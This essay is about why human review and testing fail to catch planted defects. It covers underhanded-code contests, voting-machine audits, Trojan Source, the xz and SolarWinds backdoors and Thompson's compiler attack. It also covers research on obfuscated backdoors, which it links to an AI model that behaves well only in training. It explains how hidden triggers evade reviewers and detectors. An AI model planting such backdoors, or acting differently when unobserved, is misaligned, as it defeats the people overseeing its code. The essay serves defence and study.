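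He sorted 40 of these programs by the trick they used. Nine misused macros, which make the compiler replace one piece of text with another before translating the code, so a familiar name can stand for something unexpected. Seven relied on confusing l with 1 or O with 0, five read or wrote outside the memory set aside for a list, two hid working code inside what looked like a comment, and two used `=` for `==`. The other 15 fit none of these groups.

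Wheeler then chose five countermeasures:

- Run the program with a tool that detects stray memory access.
- Restrict macros tightly.
- Forbid names that readers could confuse with numbers.
- Reformat the code and colour the comments, so that nothing can hide in them.
- Switch on a long list of compiler warnings.

Together they caught 30 of the 40. They should have caught another, but the compiler's check for misleading indentation had a bug of its own. Wheeler judged that six of the remaining nine would make a human reviewer suspicious anyway, because they used strange constructions or repeated themselves a lot. That left three programs that neither looked odd nor set off a check. One of them had to recognise a vote whether the voter typed a small or a capital N, and contained this condition:

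```
((Vote == 'n') || (Vote == 'n'))
```

The second `n` should have been `N`. The mistake is easy to see once you know it is there, but a reader who expects `n` and `N` may well see both. Wheeler suggests that compilers could warn about repeated tests, which would also catch accidental mistakes.

Wheeler acknowledges that the main weakness of the result is that he chose the countermeasures after studying the programs. He also didn't run the memory tool on every entry, and instead inferred what it would detect from how it works. The contestants weren't trying to get past these particular checks. An attacker who knows which warnings a company uses can turn them on and keep rewriting the code until the compiler gives none. Wheeler therefore proposes keeping some checks secret.

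The five checks would probably have missed Åkesson's program. It reads only memory it is allowed to read, its names don't look like numbers, it uses no macro or comment tricks, and each file is valid on its own. So 75% is best taken as the share of amateur tricks from 2004 that well-chosen automatic checks can remove. Removing them is still worthwhile, since the checks take little effort and leave the reviewer with more attention for the rest.

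Wheeler also found these defects hard to locate even with help. The contest's organiser had published a short explanation of each program, which Wheeler used to find the faulty lines, but four of the explanations were wrong, misleading or attached to code that contained no attack. According to its explanation, one program worked by swapping the letter O for a zero. The program did contain that swap, but it miscounted votes mainly because it misused a remainder operation a few lines later, so fixing only the swap would have left the main defect in place.

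Entrants in other contests exploited what readers already believe. One small Python example uses the symbol `//`, which starts a comment in Java and C++ but divides and rounds down in Python. A programmer who switches between languages may therefore skip over code that runs. In a JavaScript contest, several entrants put a comment linking to a popular programming forum above the suspicious code. The organiser admitted finding it easier to skip code with a good comment above it. A reviewer who treats an agent's fluent comments as a sign of care can make the same mistake.

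Wheeler found the attacks easier to spot as he went on and thinks training might help reviewers. But he worked through the programs from hardest to easiest, so he can't be sure how much of the improvement came from practice.

### Auditors who knew something was there

In a project called Hack-a-Vote, published in 2004, researchers at Rice University had their students plant defects in code and counted how often other students missed them. The researchers wrote a simple electronic voting machine in about 2,000 lines of clean, well-commented Java. The students, who were taking a graduate course on computer security, worked in pairs. Each pair first played a corrupt developer and had two weeks to rig the machine without getting caught. Each pair then had one week to audit two machines that other pairs had rigged.

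One pair of students programmed their machine to add votes to a party's total only on terminals numbered above two, assuming that testers wouldn't set up more than two. Another pair programmed theirs to cheat only after a certain number of ballots. Other pairs weakened the PIN system that stops people from voting twice, or wrote code that appeared to shuffle the ballots but left them in an order that could reveal who had voted for whom.

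At least one of the two auditing pairs found every hack but one. Both pairs found about two thirds of the hacks, and only one pair found nearly a third, so a single pair per machine would have missed roughly one hack in six. The hack that neither pair found was a startup option that cut the terminal off from the election officials' console.

In one hack, the students rewrote the rule for deciding whether two candidates were the same person. If one candidate's name was the beginning of another's, the program merged them, so one candidate received all the votes and the other vanished from the results. Some auditors noticed the altered code but didn't work out how it would affect an election, though a bug in the hack may have made this harder. A reviewer in that position can report that the code looks odd, but a persuasive author can reply that it is just a tidier way to compare names.

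These auditors did far better than the reviewers in the earlier security experiments. The Rice researchers list several advantages their students had over real auditors. The students had just spent two weeks changing the original program, so they could compare the rigged version with their memory of it. The code was short, clean and easy to inspect. The rules also prevented the attackers from rewriting large parts of the machine, which would have made comparison from memory useless.

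The auditors also had disadvantages. They weren't allowed to compare the files directly with the originals, which would have revealed every change in seconds. They also had other courses, and reading two machines of 2,000 lines each takes 20 hours at 200 lines an hour. That is a lot for a student's week, although two people could divide the work.

The auditors' biggest advantage may have been knowing that every machine contained a hack, though the researchers don't list it. An auditor who found nothing on Thursday had a good reason to keep looking on Friday. Someone who reviews pull requests finds nothing most of the time, usually because there is nothing to find, so they can't tell a clean program from one whose defect they missed.

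We can use the one-in-six figure to estimate roughly how much a clean report lowers the risk of a hack. Suppose one program in 100 contains a hack, and auditors miss a sixth of hacks but never raise a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance of a hack from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600. That might be low enough for a video game, but it is less reassuring for a voting machine, because the calculation treats the hack as a random one from a class of students. A real attacker would choose the subtlest hack they could think of and might have months to refine it.

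The software in real voting machines was also much larger. One commercial system, made by Diebold, had more than 50,000 lines of code, 25 times as many as Hack-a-Vote. An employee of a company that had reviewed this system said it would be easy to hide malicious code there, with a 99.9% chance that it would go unnoticed. That figure is one person's guess, but the Rice researchers also concluded that reading the code wasn't enough. They recommended that machines print each vote on paper for the voter to check, so that officials could count the papers even if the software contained malicious code.

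### A hundred marked lines

In 2007, Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, computer scientists at Berkeley, gave reviewers a much smaller program. Their voting program, Pvote, has 460 lines of Python, partly because the screen design is in a separate file that officials prepare in advance. They had tried to make Pvote as secure and as easy to verify as they could. After expert reviewers had studied it, Yee and Wagner planted a defect in it and asked them to look again.

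Wagner described the conditions of the review six years later, when he posted the altered code as a puzzle. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reprinted the puzzle. The reviewers knew that a marked 100-line region of one file contained at least one bug. At 200 lines an hour, that region takes half an hour to read. They could also read the papers on Pvote's design and a document arguing in detail that the program was secure, and they could question its developers.

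Yee and Wagner were imitating a dishonest insider, so they warned the reviewers to treat them as adversaries who might lie. But they promised to answer truthfully any factual question the reviewers could in principle check themselves, such as how a Python feature works or what the program does when run, which saved time without requiring trust. A reviewer could apply the same rule to a coding agent by asking it for facts they can check and giving no weight to its assurance that a function is safe.

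The planted bug would go undetected in the test that election officials normally run, in which they cast a few ballots, with at least one vote for each candidate, and check the totals.

Wagner left the answer out of his post so that readers could try the puzzle, and he left out the reviewers' results too. The post does describe what he and Yee thought experts would need for the exercise to be worth their time: a warning, a marked region of 100 lines, full documentation and developers on call. Someone who receives a machine-written program usually has none of these, except perhaps a developer on call if the agent that wrote it can still answer questions.

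### When the text isn't what runs

These auditors could all assume that the text they read was the program. But several steps separate the text on a reviewer's screen from the instructions a processor executes, and an attacker can interfere with any of them.

The code a person sees on a screen can differ from the code a compiler reads. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson at Cambridge described a class of attacks that exploit this difference, which they named Trojan Source. Unicode, the international standard for text, includes invisible characters that change the direction in which text is displayed, so that Arabic and Hebrew, which run from right to left, can be mixed with English. A compiler mostly ignores direction and reads characters in the order in which the file stores them. With a few invisible characters, an attacker can make a line look like a harmless comment to a person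 while the compiler treats part of it as code. Boucher and Anderson showed that this worked in C, Java, Python, Rust and several other languages.

They also described a simpler attack that uses characters that look alike. The Greek capital alpha and the Latin capital A can look identical on screen, so two different functions could appear to have the same name. Wheeler had warned about this in 2020 and suggested allowing only plain English characters in source files, or at least only a known set of safe ones. He also considered a looser rule that would restrict the code but allow any characters in comments. That would stop the lookalike letters in function names but not the invisible characters, which can work from inside a comment. The strict rule stops both, but it also prevents programmers from writing comments in Arabic.

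Many editors, compilers and code-hosting sites now warn about characters that change the direction of text. These characters are one of the few kinds of hidden defect that a program can check for almost completely, because it only has to search the file for them.

Developers keep an open-source program's source code in a public repository, but they often package it for release as a separate archive that also contains files to help build it. People who review the repository assume that the archive has the same contents. In early 2024, that assumption was wrong for XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes.

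Someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to xz for more than two years and became one of its maintainers. This person then added compressed files to the repository, supposedly as test samples. Reviewers expect such files to be unreadable and have little reason to study them. The release archive also contained a changed build script, missing from the repository, that extracted hidden code from the samples and put it into the finished program. On certain Linux systems, this code would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on other people's servers.

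Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after noticing that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to xz. By then, the altered versions had reached mostly experimental and pre-release editions of Linux. Anyone who read the repository before Freund did could not have found the script that set off the attack, because it wasn't there.

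The affair also produced the kind of example Craver gave prizes for. Jia Tan had submitted a small test that checked whether the computer supported a security feature, so that xz could use it. A stray full stop made the test always fail, so copies of xz built with it never used the feature. People would surely have called the full stop a typo if the backdoor had not been discovered. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, removed it after the backdoor became public and described the test as sabotaged.

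Reproducible builds are one defence against tampering between the source code and the finished program. The developers set up their tools so that anybody who compiles the same source code gets identical machine code. This takes some effort, because compilers and packaging tools often include the date, the name of a folder, or files in whatever order the disk returns them. Once the developers have removed these differences, several people who don't know each other can build the program and compare results. If one result is different, somebody's machine has added something to the program.

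In 2020, investigators found that intruders had got into the build system of SolarWinds, a company whose network software thousands of organisations used. The intruders' software swapped in an altered source file during compilation. The company's stored source code stayed clean, so its developers could not have found the problem by reading it. The right defence would have been to build the program a second time on an untouched machine, because the result would have differed from the compromised build.

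Reproducible builds wouldn't have stopped the xz backdoor by themselves. Everyone who built xz from the release archive ran the same malicious script and would have got the same malicious program, so their results would have matched. The useful comparison was between the archive and the repository. A matching build connects a program to a particular set of files, and a reviewer who wants to rely on it has to have read those files, including the build scripts and the dull test samples.

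### The compiler's secret

The problem is hardest at the last step, the compiler. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program, often written in the language it translates, so developers use the existing compiler to translate the source code of the next one.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden abilities. When it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. When it translates a compiler, it adds both hidden abilities to the new one. Once the altered compiler exists as machine code, the attacker can delete the malicious lines from its source, and every compiler built with it will still have both abilities. A reviewer could then read all the source code of the password program and the compiler and find nothing malicious. Thompson concluded,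 "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Reproducible builds don't help here if everybody uses the same compiler, because every build will contain the same hidden defect. But Wheeler developed a method for detecting it, called diverse double-compiling, which he described in full in a 2009 dissertation. It requires the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from somewhere else.

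1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler.
2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

The compiler produced in the first step will have different machine code from the suspect, because the second compiler chooses instructions differently. But it should behave as the source code requires, so when it translates that source code in the second step, it should choose the same instructions as an untampered copy of the suspect would. If the suspect was made by compiling its own source with itself, and its output doesn't vary from run to run, the result of the second step should be identical to the suspect. Hidden code that exists only in the suspect's machine code would show up as a difference.

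The second compiler can be slow, and even untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it doesn't contain the same hidden code as the first. An attacker would have trouble planting matching code in two compilers with different authors and histories. Anyone still worried can repeat the comparison with a third.

A match is good evidence that the suspect compiler's machine code corresponds to its source, and Thompson's attack no longer works against someone who has read that source. Few people have read it, because a major compiler has millions of lines. The results would also match if the compiler's source contained a defect like the mismatch between Åkesson's two files, because both routes would translate it faithfully.

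## What no inspection of code can guarantee

Comparing builds can't expose a defect in the source code itself, so somebody has to find it by inspecting the code. People miss such defects, so it helps to have a tool that reads a program's text and works out whether the program could ever behave in a way we want to rule out. Programmers use such tools, but nobody can write one that is right about every program.

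### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no mechanical method can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. A behavioural property depends only on what a program does, so two programs that always give the same results either both have it or both lack it. One example is "returns 0 for some input". Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the text itself, such as "contains an if-statement", which a simple search can settle.

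The proof shows that such a method would also solve the halting problem, which Turing had proved impossible. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever returns "admin". Take any program `a` that can't crash and any input `i`, and write this function around them:

```
def t(name):
    a(i)
    return "admin"
```

If `a` stops on `i`, then `t` returns "admin", whatever the name. If `a` runs forever on `i`, `t` never gets past its first step and returns nothing. We could therefore use the checker's verdict on `t` to find out whether `a` stops on `i`, without running `t`, because the checker only reads its text. Since `a` and `i` could be anything, the checker would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

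The same trick works for other behavioural properties if we replace the last line with the body of a program that has the property. This requires that a program that runs forever lacks the property. If a program that runs forever has the property, we can use the opposite property instead, because a method that decides one also decides the other.

Turing's result has a short proof too. Suppose a function `halts(p, x)` could always tell whether program p stops on input x. Somebody could then write a program d that takes a program's text p, calls `halts(p, p)`, and runs forever if the answer is yes or stops if it is no. Run on its own text, d would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so `halts` cannot exist.

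Rice's theorem rules out only a method that covers every program, always finishes and is never wrong. Useful tools give up at least one of these properties. A cautious checker might report "never returns admin" when every return statement contains a fixed word other than "admin", and "unknown" otherwise. It would never be wrong, but it would help little with a program that assembles its results from pieces. Other tools accept only restricted programs. A Java compiler rejects a program that stores text in a whole-number variable, even if that line is in a branch that never runs. This excludes some harmless programs, but those the compiler accepts don't contain this mistake.

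The theorem doesn't make any particular program unknowable, either. Somebody may yet prove that the Collatz loop always stops.

It also assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. If a program takes two 64-bit numbers and always finishes quickly, a checker could in principle try all 2^128 pairs, but at a billion pairs a second this would take about 10 sextillion years. A checker that works from the program's text is useful here only if it can find a shortcut in that text.

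### Could the text be as useless as a black box?

Cryptographers have studied whether a programmer could remove every such shortcut. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first presented in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues defined an ideal obfuscator, which turns a program into another that gives the same results and isn't vastly longer or slower. The new program must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that anything a reader could efficiently work out from its text, they could also efficiently work out just by running the original.

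Formally, for every efficient attacker that reads the obfuscated code and answers yes or no, there must be an efficient simulator that answers yes with almost the same probability. The simulator can run the original program but not read its code. As programs grow, the difference between the two probabilities must shrink faster than one over any fixed power of the program's size.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their counterexample behaves specially when it receives its own code. Here is a simplified version:

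```
def f(mode, x):
    if mode == 0:
        return B if x == A else 0
    return run(x, 0, A) == B
```

A and B are long random numbers stored in the program. In mode 0, `f` returns B if its input is A, and otherwise returns 0. In mode 1, it treats its input as the text of another program, runs that program in mode 0 on A, and checks whether the result is B.

Someone who has an obfuscated copy of `f` can run it in mode 1 with its own text as the input, without knowing A or B. However scrambled the text is, the copy still returns B for A, so the answer is True. If a program `g` is the same except that mode 0 always returns 0, the same experiment on `g` gives False. Anyone who has the text can therefore tell which of the two programs it is. Someone who can only run the programs can't tell them apart unless they guess A or B. If the numbers are 128 bits long, each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance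 of being right.

One complication in the full proof is that a circuit (a fixed network of logic gates) accepts inputs of only one size, which may be too small to hold its own description. Barak and colleagues got around this and proved a stronger result. For some families of programs, a short calculation recovers the original source code from any program that behaves the same way.

The paper calls its counterexample "somewhat contrived", and the result should give a reviewer little comfort. The counterexample shows that nobody can hide everything about every program, but not that a reader can find the one fact they need in a given program.

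### Hiding which program it was

Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient reader should be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For example, if two programs of the same size both add up the positive numbers in a list, one plainly and one in a tangled way, such a reader couldn't tell their obfuscated versions apart.

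An impractically slow way to do this is to list every program of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and output the first one that behaves identically. Both versions of the adding program would lead to the same text, so the reader could learn nothing about how the original was written.

For years nobody knew a trustworthy way to do it quickly. Researchers proposed many schemes, but all of them needed assumptions made up for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of those. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, then built a scheme for all circuits of reasonable size from four assumptions that cryptographers already used for other things:

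- If someone adds a small error to each of many linear equations with secret unknowns, the answers look random.
- The same is true if only a few equations contain errors but those errors can be any size.
- In certain pairs of algebraic groups, someone who sees g^x and g^y can't tell g^(xy) from a random element.
- Some function stretches a short random string of bits into a longer one that still looks random, even though each new bit depends on only a fixed number of the old ones.

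Nobody has proved these assumptions, and the scheme requires them to hold even against attackers with much more time than cryptographers usually allow. But people have tried for years to refute them, and the assumption about a few large errors has roots in the 1950s.

The scheme is nowhere near usable. Sahai told Communications of the ACM that its overhead is so high that even estimating it is impractical. An older scheme from 2016, built on techniques that cryptographers now consider insecure, needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory and three minutes to run a program that just recognises one 80-bit number. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a way to remove a major source of the overhead, but still describes this kind of obfuscation as "far from practical". The 2026 roadmap for PSE's related project, *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation with inputs of at least 64 bits as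 a goal and gives its overall progress as 10%.

A reviewer is therefore very unlikely to receive a program protected this way. But any programmer can hide one important fact in readable code with only a standard tool.

### A branch that nobody can open

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a 256-bit number. Calculating the number takes a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to go from the number back to a text that produces it. Suppose an agent writes this login function, which accepts only passwords of 16 letters and digits:

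```
def login(user, password):
    if sha256(password) == STORED:
        return "admin"
    return look_up(user, password)
```

`STORED` is a number written elsewhere in the file. A reader can see within seconds that there may be a password that makes anyone an administrator, whatever name they type. Testers probably won't find any sign of it, because ordinary logins would work normally. There are 62^16 possible passwords, about 4.8 × 10^28, so a billion random tests would have roughly a 1 in 48 quintillion chance of including the right one.

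But reading the code doesn't reveal the password. Trying every possibility at a trillion guesses a second would take about 1.5 billion years, though an easy password could be found sooner. The reader can't be sure that a working password exists. Perhaps the author typed a random number into `STORED`, and the branch will never run. So even a reader who understands every line can't say whether anyone without an account could ever become an administrator.

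The reviewer can decide without answering that question. If the specification gives administrator rights only to people on a list, the branch shouldn't be there, and the reviewer can reject the program. If the specification calls for an emergency password, the same lines may be fine. Storing a hash keeps the password safe from people who read the code, so the hash alone is no reason to suspect the author.

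Indistinguishability obfuscation could hide the branch itself. Imagine three versions of `login`, padded to the same length and then obfuscated. The clean version has no special branch. The dead version has the branch, but `STORED` is a random number. In the live version, `STORED` is the hash of a random password that the attacker knows.

There are 2^256 possible values for `STORED` and only about 2^95 passwords, so a random value almost certainly matches the hash of none of them. The dead version then behaves exactly like the clean one, and obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The dead and live versions differ only in `STORED`. A good hash of a random password should look like a random number, so a reader can't tell them apart either. So nobody can efficiently tell the live version from the clean one, even though the live version has a working backdoor.

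### Catching the trigger when somebody uses it

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise its trigger when someone enters it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game between an attacker and a defender. Every program in the game answers yes or no and belongs to a class that both players know beforehand, such as decision trees.

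1. The attacker chooses a clean program and how likely each input is.
2. A random draw from those inputs determines the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered program that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and disagrees with the clean program on at most a tiny share of inputs, called ε.
4. The defender receives either the clean program with a random input or the altered program with its trigger, and has to decide which. Each case has a probability of one half.

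The defender can read the whole program and run it. A defender who guesses wins half the time, so a class counts as defendable only if the defender can win almost every time once ε is small enough.

The game tests the defender only if the trigger is random. Suppose every program in the class answers yes to exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing the clean program could choose one that answers yes to the trigger, then alter it to answer yes to a different input instead. The clean and altered programs would look equally normal, so the defender could only guess.

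A defender can easily guard against an unobfuscated backdoor like the one in `login` by checking whether a typed password triggers the special branch. Christiano and colleagues use a similar example, in which each program treats one input as a special case and the defender checks whether the input is that one.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can also win without understanding the program's text. They run the program on random inputs, which rarely include any where the attacker changed the answer. They use the results to predict what a normal program of that class would answer on the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh samples, take the majority prediction, and compare it with the program's actual answer on that input.

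This works if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains, for every possible pattern of answers, a program that produces it. A more flexible class has a larger d, so the attacker can escape detection while changing a smaller share of inputs. The general method is far too slow to use, but a fast version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

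### Why a decision tree gives its trigger away

Decision trees allow a much quicker defence, at least when every combination of yes-or-no inputs is equally likely. The defender counts how many different questions the tree asks about an input and raises the alarm if there are too many.

A path with d questions applies to 1/2^d of all inputs. If the clean and altered trees disagree on the trigger, they also disagree on every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees. If those paths have d and d* questions, these inputs make up at least 1/2^(d + d*) of all inputs. The attacker may change the output on only a very small share of inputs, so at least one of the paths must be long. A random trigger is unlikely to be on a long path in the clean tree, because a tree with a limited number of endings can't send many inputs down long paths. The long path is therefore nearly always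 in the altered tree.

In one example, each tree has at most 1,000 endings, the attacker changes fewer than one input in 10 billion, and the defender raises the alarm when an input's path has 17 or more questions. Each path that long covers at most one input in 131,072, so all such paths in a clean tree together cover less than 1% of inputs, and false alarms are rare. This also means that in at least 99% of cases, the trigger's path in the clean tree has 16 questions or fewer. Its paths in the clean and altered trees must total at least 34 questions, so the path in the altered tree has at least 18 and sets off the alarm.

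This takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the program reaches its answer. But their proof works only if the inputs are evenly spread, and real loan applications aren't. For example, income and job title are related, so a path with many questions may still apply to plenty of people.

### Why general circuits can hide it

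Christiano and colleagues proved that, for circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defender can detect a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing, even when given the full circuit and the trigger. The proof assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation exists and that some functions are easy to calculate but hard to reverse.

The clean program in their proof is an obfuscated function that uses a secret key to give each input a random-looking yes or no. To alter it, the attacker replaces the key with a "punctured" one, which gives the right answer for every input except the trigger and reveals nothing about the right answer there. The attacker then writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program and obfuscates the result.

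To see why the defender can't notice, suppose the attacker had written in the right answer instead. That program would behave exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation would make the two indistinguishable. Changing the stored answer to a wrong one doesn't help the defender, because nothing in the program indicates which answer is right. With `login`, a guard could check whether a password opened the special branch, but here obfuscation hides whether there is a special branch.

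It is unlikely that anyone will meet this exact construction, but a much simpler example shows how the form of a program can hide a trigger. Suppose a program should answer yes when c and d are both true. Here are two altered versions of it in Python:

```
(a and b and c) or (d and c)

((a or (d and b)) and b or (d and c)) and c
```

Both versions are wrong only when a, b and c are true and d is false. The group `a and b and c` makes this extra case easy to see in the upper version, while the lower version spreads it through the whole formula. Thomas Read found the general pattern, which Christiano and colleagues include as a warning. With 20 conditions instead of four, only one input in 1,048,576 gets the wrong answer. The upper version then contains a group that is true for one random input in 524,288, so a tool that looks for rare events would flag it. In the lower version, every step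 receives each combination of its inputs at least one time in eight, so no step looks unusual. Rewriting the formula before checking it might expose the trigger.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI model that cooperates in training but not elsewhere. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, though it could plausibly produce a model that is hard to read in a looser sense. They add that a defender with the original key could easily find the construction's trigger. Someone who receives a machine-written program can likewise ask for what it was made from, such as an earlier readable version.

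### Choosing what to accept

These results give a reviewer a reason to care about the form of a program before anyone writes it. A bank that wants loan rules from an agent could ask for a decision tree instead of arbitrary Python. The twenty-level tree described earlier has too many endings for a person to check, but a computer can check them all. Each ending corresponds to a list of twenty answers, so if the bank can state its policy in terms of the same questions, the computer can find every approval the policy forbids. For a general circuit, the computer would have to determine whether any input produces a given output, and no known method does this quickly for every circuit.

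Some decisions need an enormous tree or don't fit into yes-or-no questions at all, so an agent limited to this simpler form may leave out cases that matter. The theorem about decision trees also doesn't certify the bank's program. A real attacker can choose a trigger rather than use a random one, and the program may also contain ordinary mistakes, which the game doesn't cover.

Inspecting code can still be useful, because the impossibility results are about the worst programs that anyone could write. A payroll program doesn't usually contain an arbitrary program `a` that may run forever, and a reviewer who finds one has reason to question it. The reviewers who missed a negative number of holiday days could have caught it despite Rice's theorem. Even so, ordinary code can be hard to understand. Barak and colleagues remark that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs"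 and that programmers have to work hard to prevent it.

A reviewer can refuse any program that comes without an argument for its correctness, such as a proof that a computer can check, so they don't have to reach a verdict on every program. Rice's theorem allows this because the reviewer only has to check the argument and may reject programs that are correct. The author has to find the argument, which is fair because they can change the program until there is one.

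Often the change is small. Nobody can currently prove that the Collatz loop stops for every positive number, but its author can add a counter:

```
steps = 0
while n != 1 and steps < 10_000:
    steps = steps + 1
    if n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    else:
        n = (3 * n + 1) // 2
```

Now anyone can see that the loop stops after at most 10,000 steps, even if a visitor types 0. The program may stop too early for a number that would eventually have reached 1, so the author has to decide what it should do then, and the reviewer has to check that this is acceptable.

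## Testing a program in place of reading it

Few programs come with a proof, and many are too long to read, so reviewers often rely on tests. A test runs the program on a chosen input and checks whether the output is right, using what programmers call a test oracle. The oracle can be a list of expected answers, another program that does the same job, or a person looking at the screen.

Testing a program doesn't require understanding its code, which is a big advantage when nobody understands it. But a test covers only the inputs somebody tried, while a reader may be able to work out what the program would do with the rest. Researchers began comparing the two methods in the 1970s.

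### Readers and testers on the same programs

Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, had 59 experienced professionals look for errors in a small PL/I program using seven methods. Going through the code in a group worked about as well as running it. Neither worked well, since people working alone found only about a third of the known errors on average. Individual results also varied greatly, so who looked for the errors may have mattered more than which method they used.

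Reading did better in a larger experiment at the University of Maryland and NASA. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, trained 32 professional programmers and 42 students in three methods:

- Code readers worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared it with the specification. They never ran the program.
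- Functional testers had the specification and could run the program. They tried typical inputs and inputs at the edges of what the specification allowed.
- Structural testers had the code and wrote tests until every statement had run at least once. Only then did they get the specification, so that they could judge the outputs.

Everyone used each of the three methods on a different program. The four programs contained 34 faults in total, many of which the original programmers had made by accident.

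The professionals found more faults by reading than by testing. Readers found a share of a program's faults that was 16 percentage points higher than the average for the two kinds of testing, and functional testers found 11 points more than structural testers. Readers also found about 1.5 more faults per hour. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, recalls that the readers found about half of the faults, which would put functional testing at roughly 40% and structural testing at just under 30%.

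The readers also had a better idea of how well they had done. They correctly thought they had found about half of the faults, while the functional testers thought they had found nearly all. Even after the experiment, more than 90% of the participants believed functional testing had worked best.

One reason for the testers' poor results is that they had to judge for themselves whether the output was correct. They reported only about 70% of the faults visible in the output they had produced, and overlooked the rest. They ran 97% of the statements on average, but those who ran more didn't find more faults. Structural testing was especially weak on faults of omission, such as a missing check for negative holiday days, because a test can't run code that was never written. In 44% of the cases where a program had such faults, structural testers found none of them.

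### Why the experiments disagree

The students' results were less clear. In one group, reading and functional testing found the same number of faults, and structural testing found fewer. In a second, smaller group, the three methods did not differ. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 1995 with 50 students and small C programs. Those students did about equally well with every method but worked fastest with functional testing.

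Experience probably explains part of the difference. The professionals had worked for ten years on average, and most of the Maryland students had worked for less than two. The professionals had mainly used functional testing before, so habit doesn't explain the difference. Basili thinks the reading method also mattered. In Myers's experiment people simply read, while the Maryland readers followed a set procedure that required them to write down what each piece did. But the students also followed this procedure and did no better with it than with functional testing, so it can't be the whole explanation.

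Reading was also less effective outside the experiment. When Basili's laboratory at NASA made it a standard step, it had very little effect on the number of defects. He suspected that developers read less carefully because they expected testing to catch their mistakes. In a further experiment, developers who knew they couldn't test afterwards read more effectively, which supported his suspicion. Someone reviewing a pull request may well read less carefully too if they can see that the automatic tests have passed.

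The most effective approach in Myers's experiment was to have two people test the program separately and pool their findings. Basili reports a similar benefit from a NASA project of about 40,000 lines in which two developers read all of the code. Only 26% of the faults turned up in both readings. He took this as a sign that the developers weren't applying the method consistently, but it also means a single reader would have missed many faults.

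We can use the overlap to estimate how much both readers missed. Suppose each has the same chance p of finding any fault, and their successes are unrelated. Then they have p² of the faults in common and find 2p − p² between them. If 26% of the faults found by either reader were found by both, p is about 41%, and the pair find about 66% of all the faults and miss about a third. The share they miss is probably higher, because a fault that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other too.

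Combining a reader with a tester should help more, because they tend to find different faults. In the Maryland experiment, readers found more interface faults, where one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another. Functional testers found more control faults, where the program takes the wrong branch. If a reader finds 50% of the faults, a tester finds 40%, and their results are statistically independent, together they find 70%.

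These percentages come from programs of up to 365 lines, which a person can read in two hours. Neither experiment shows how testing and reading would compare on half a million lines, which is too many to read in full. The faults were also honest mistakes or imitations of them. A saboteur can design a fault to evade whichever method the reviewer will use, as students did with a voting machine that cheated only after a certain number of ballots.

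### How much a clean test run proves

If a program passes many random tests, we can calculate an upper limit on how often it fails. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs. The chance that it passes n random tests is then (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, we can rule out that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest p we can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which makes it about 3/n. So after 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, and after a million it is probably below 3 in a million.

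The rule requires independent tests drawn from the same mix of inputs the program will meet in use, which can be hard to ensure. The faulty assertion about `has_close_elements`, for example, goes wrong only when a list contains the same number twice. Suppose two testers each try a million random lists of five numbers. The first uses whole numbers between 1 and 10, so about 70% of the lists contain a repeat and the fault shows up almost immediately. The second uses Python's standard random fractions, which have about nine quadrillion possible values, so the chance that any of the million lists contains a repeat is around one in a billion. The second tester would almost certainly miss the fault, but could truthfully report as many random tests as the first.

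Even perfectly chosen tests can't establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued this in 1993 about software that people's lives depend on. For the most dangerous failures in a passenger jet, engineers aim for no more than one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule above, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand computers working in parallel would still need 34 years, and any failure or change to the program would mean starting again.

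Random tests are also nearly useless against a planted trigger like the password in `login`. Even if the trigger is only a 64-bit number, a billion random tests have about a 5 in 100 billion chance of including it. The rule of 3/n still correctly puts the program's failure rate on random inputs below 3 in a billion, but an attacker who knows the number can enter it deliberately.

### When the oracle shares the mistake

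A person can't check the outputs of a billion tests, so the oracle, which determines whether each output is correct, has to be automated. One solution is to have somebody else write a second program from the same specification, then run both and investigate whenever their outputs differ. This works as long as the two programs don't contain the same mistakes.

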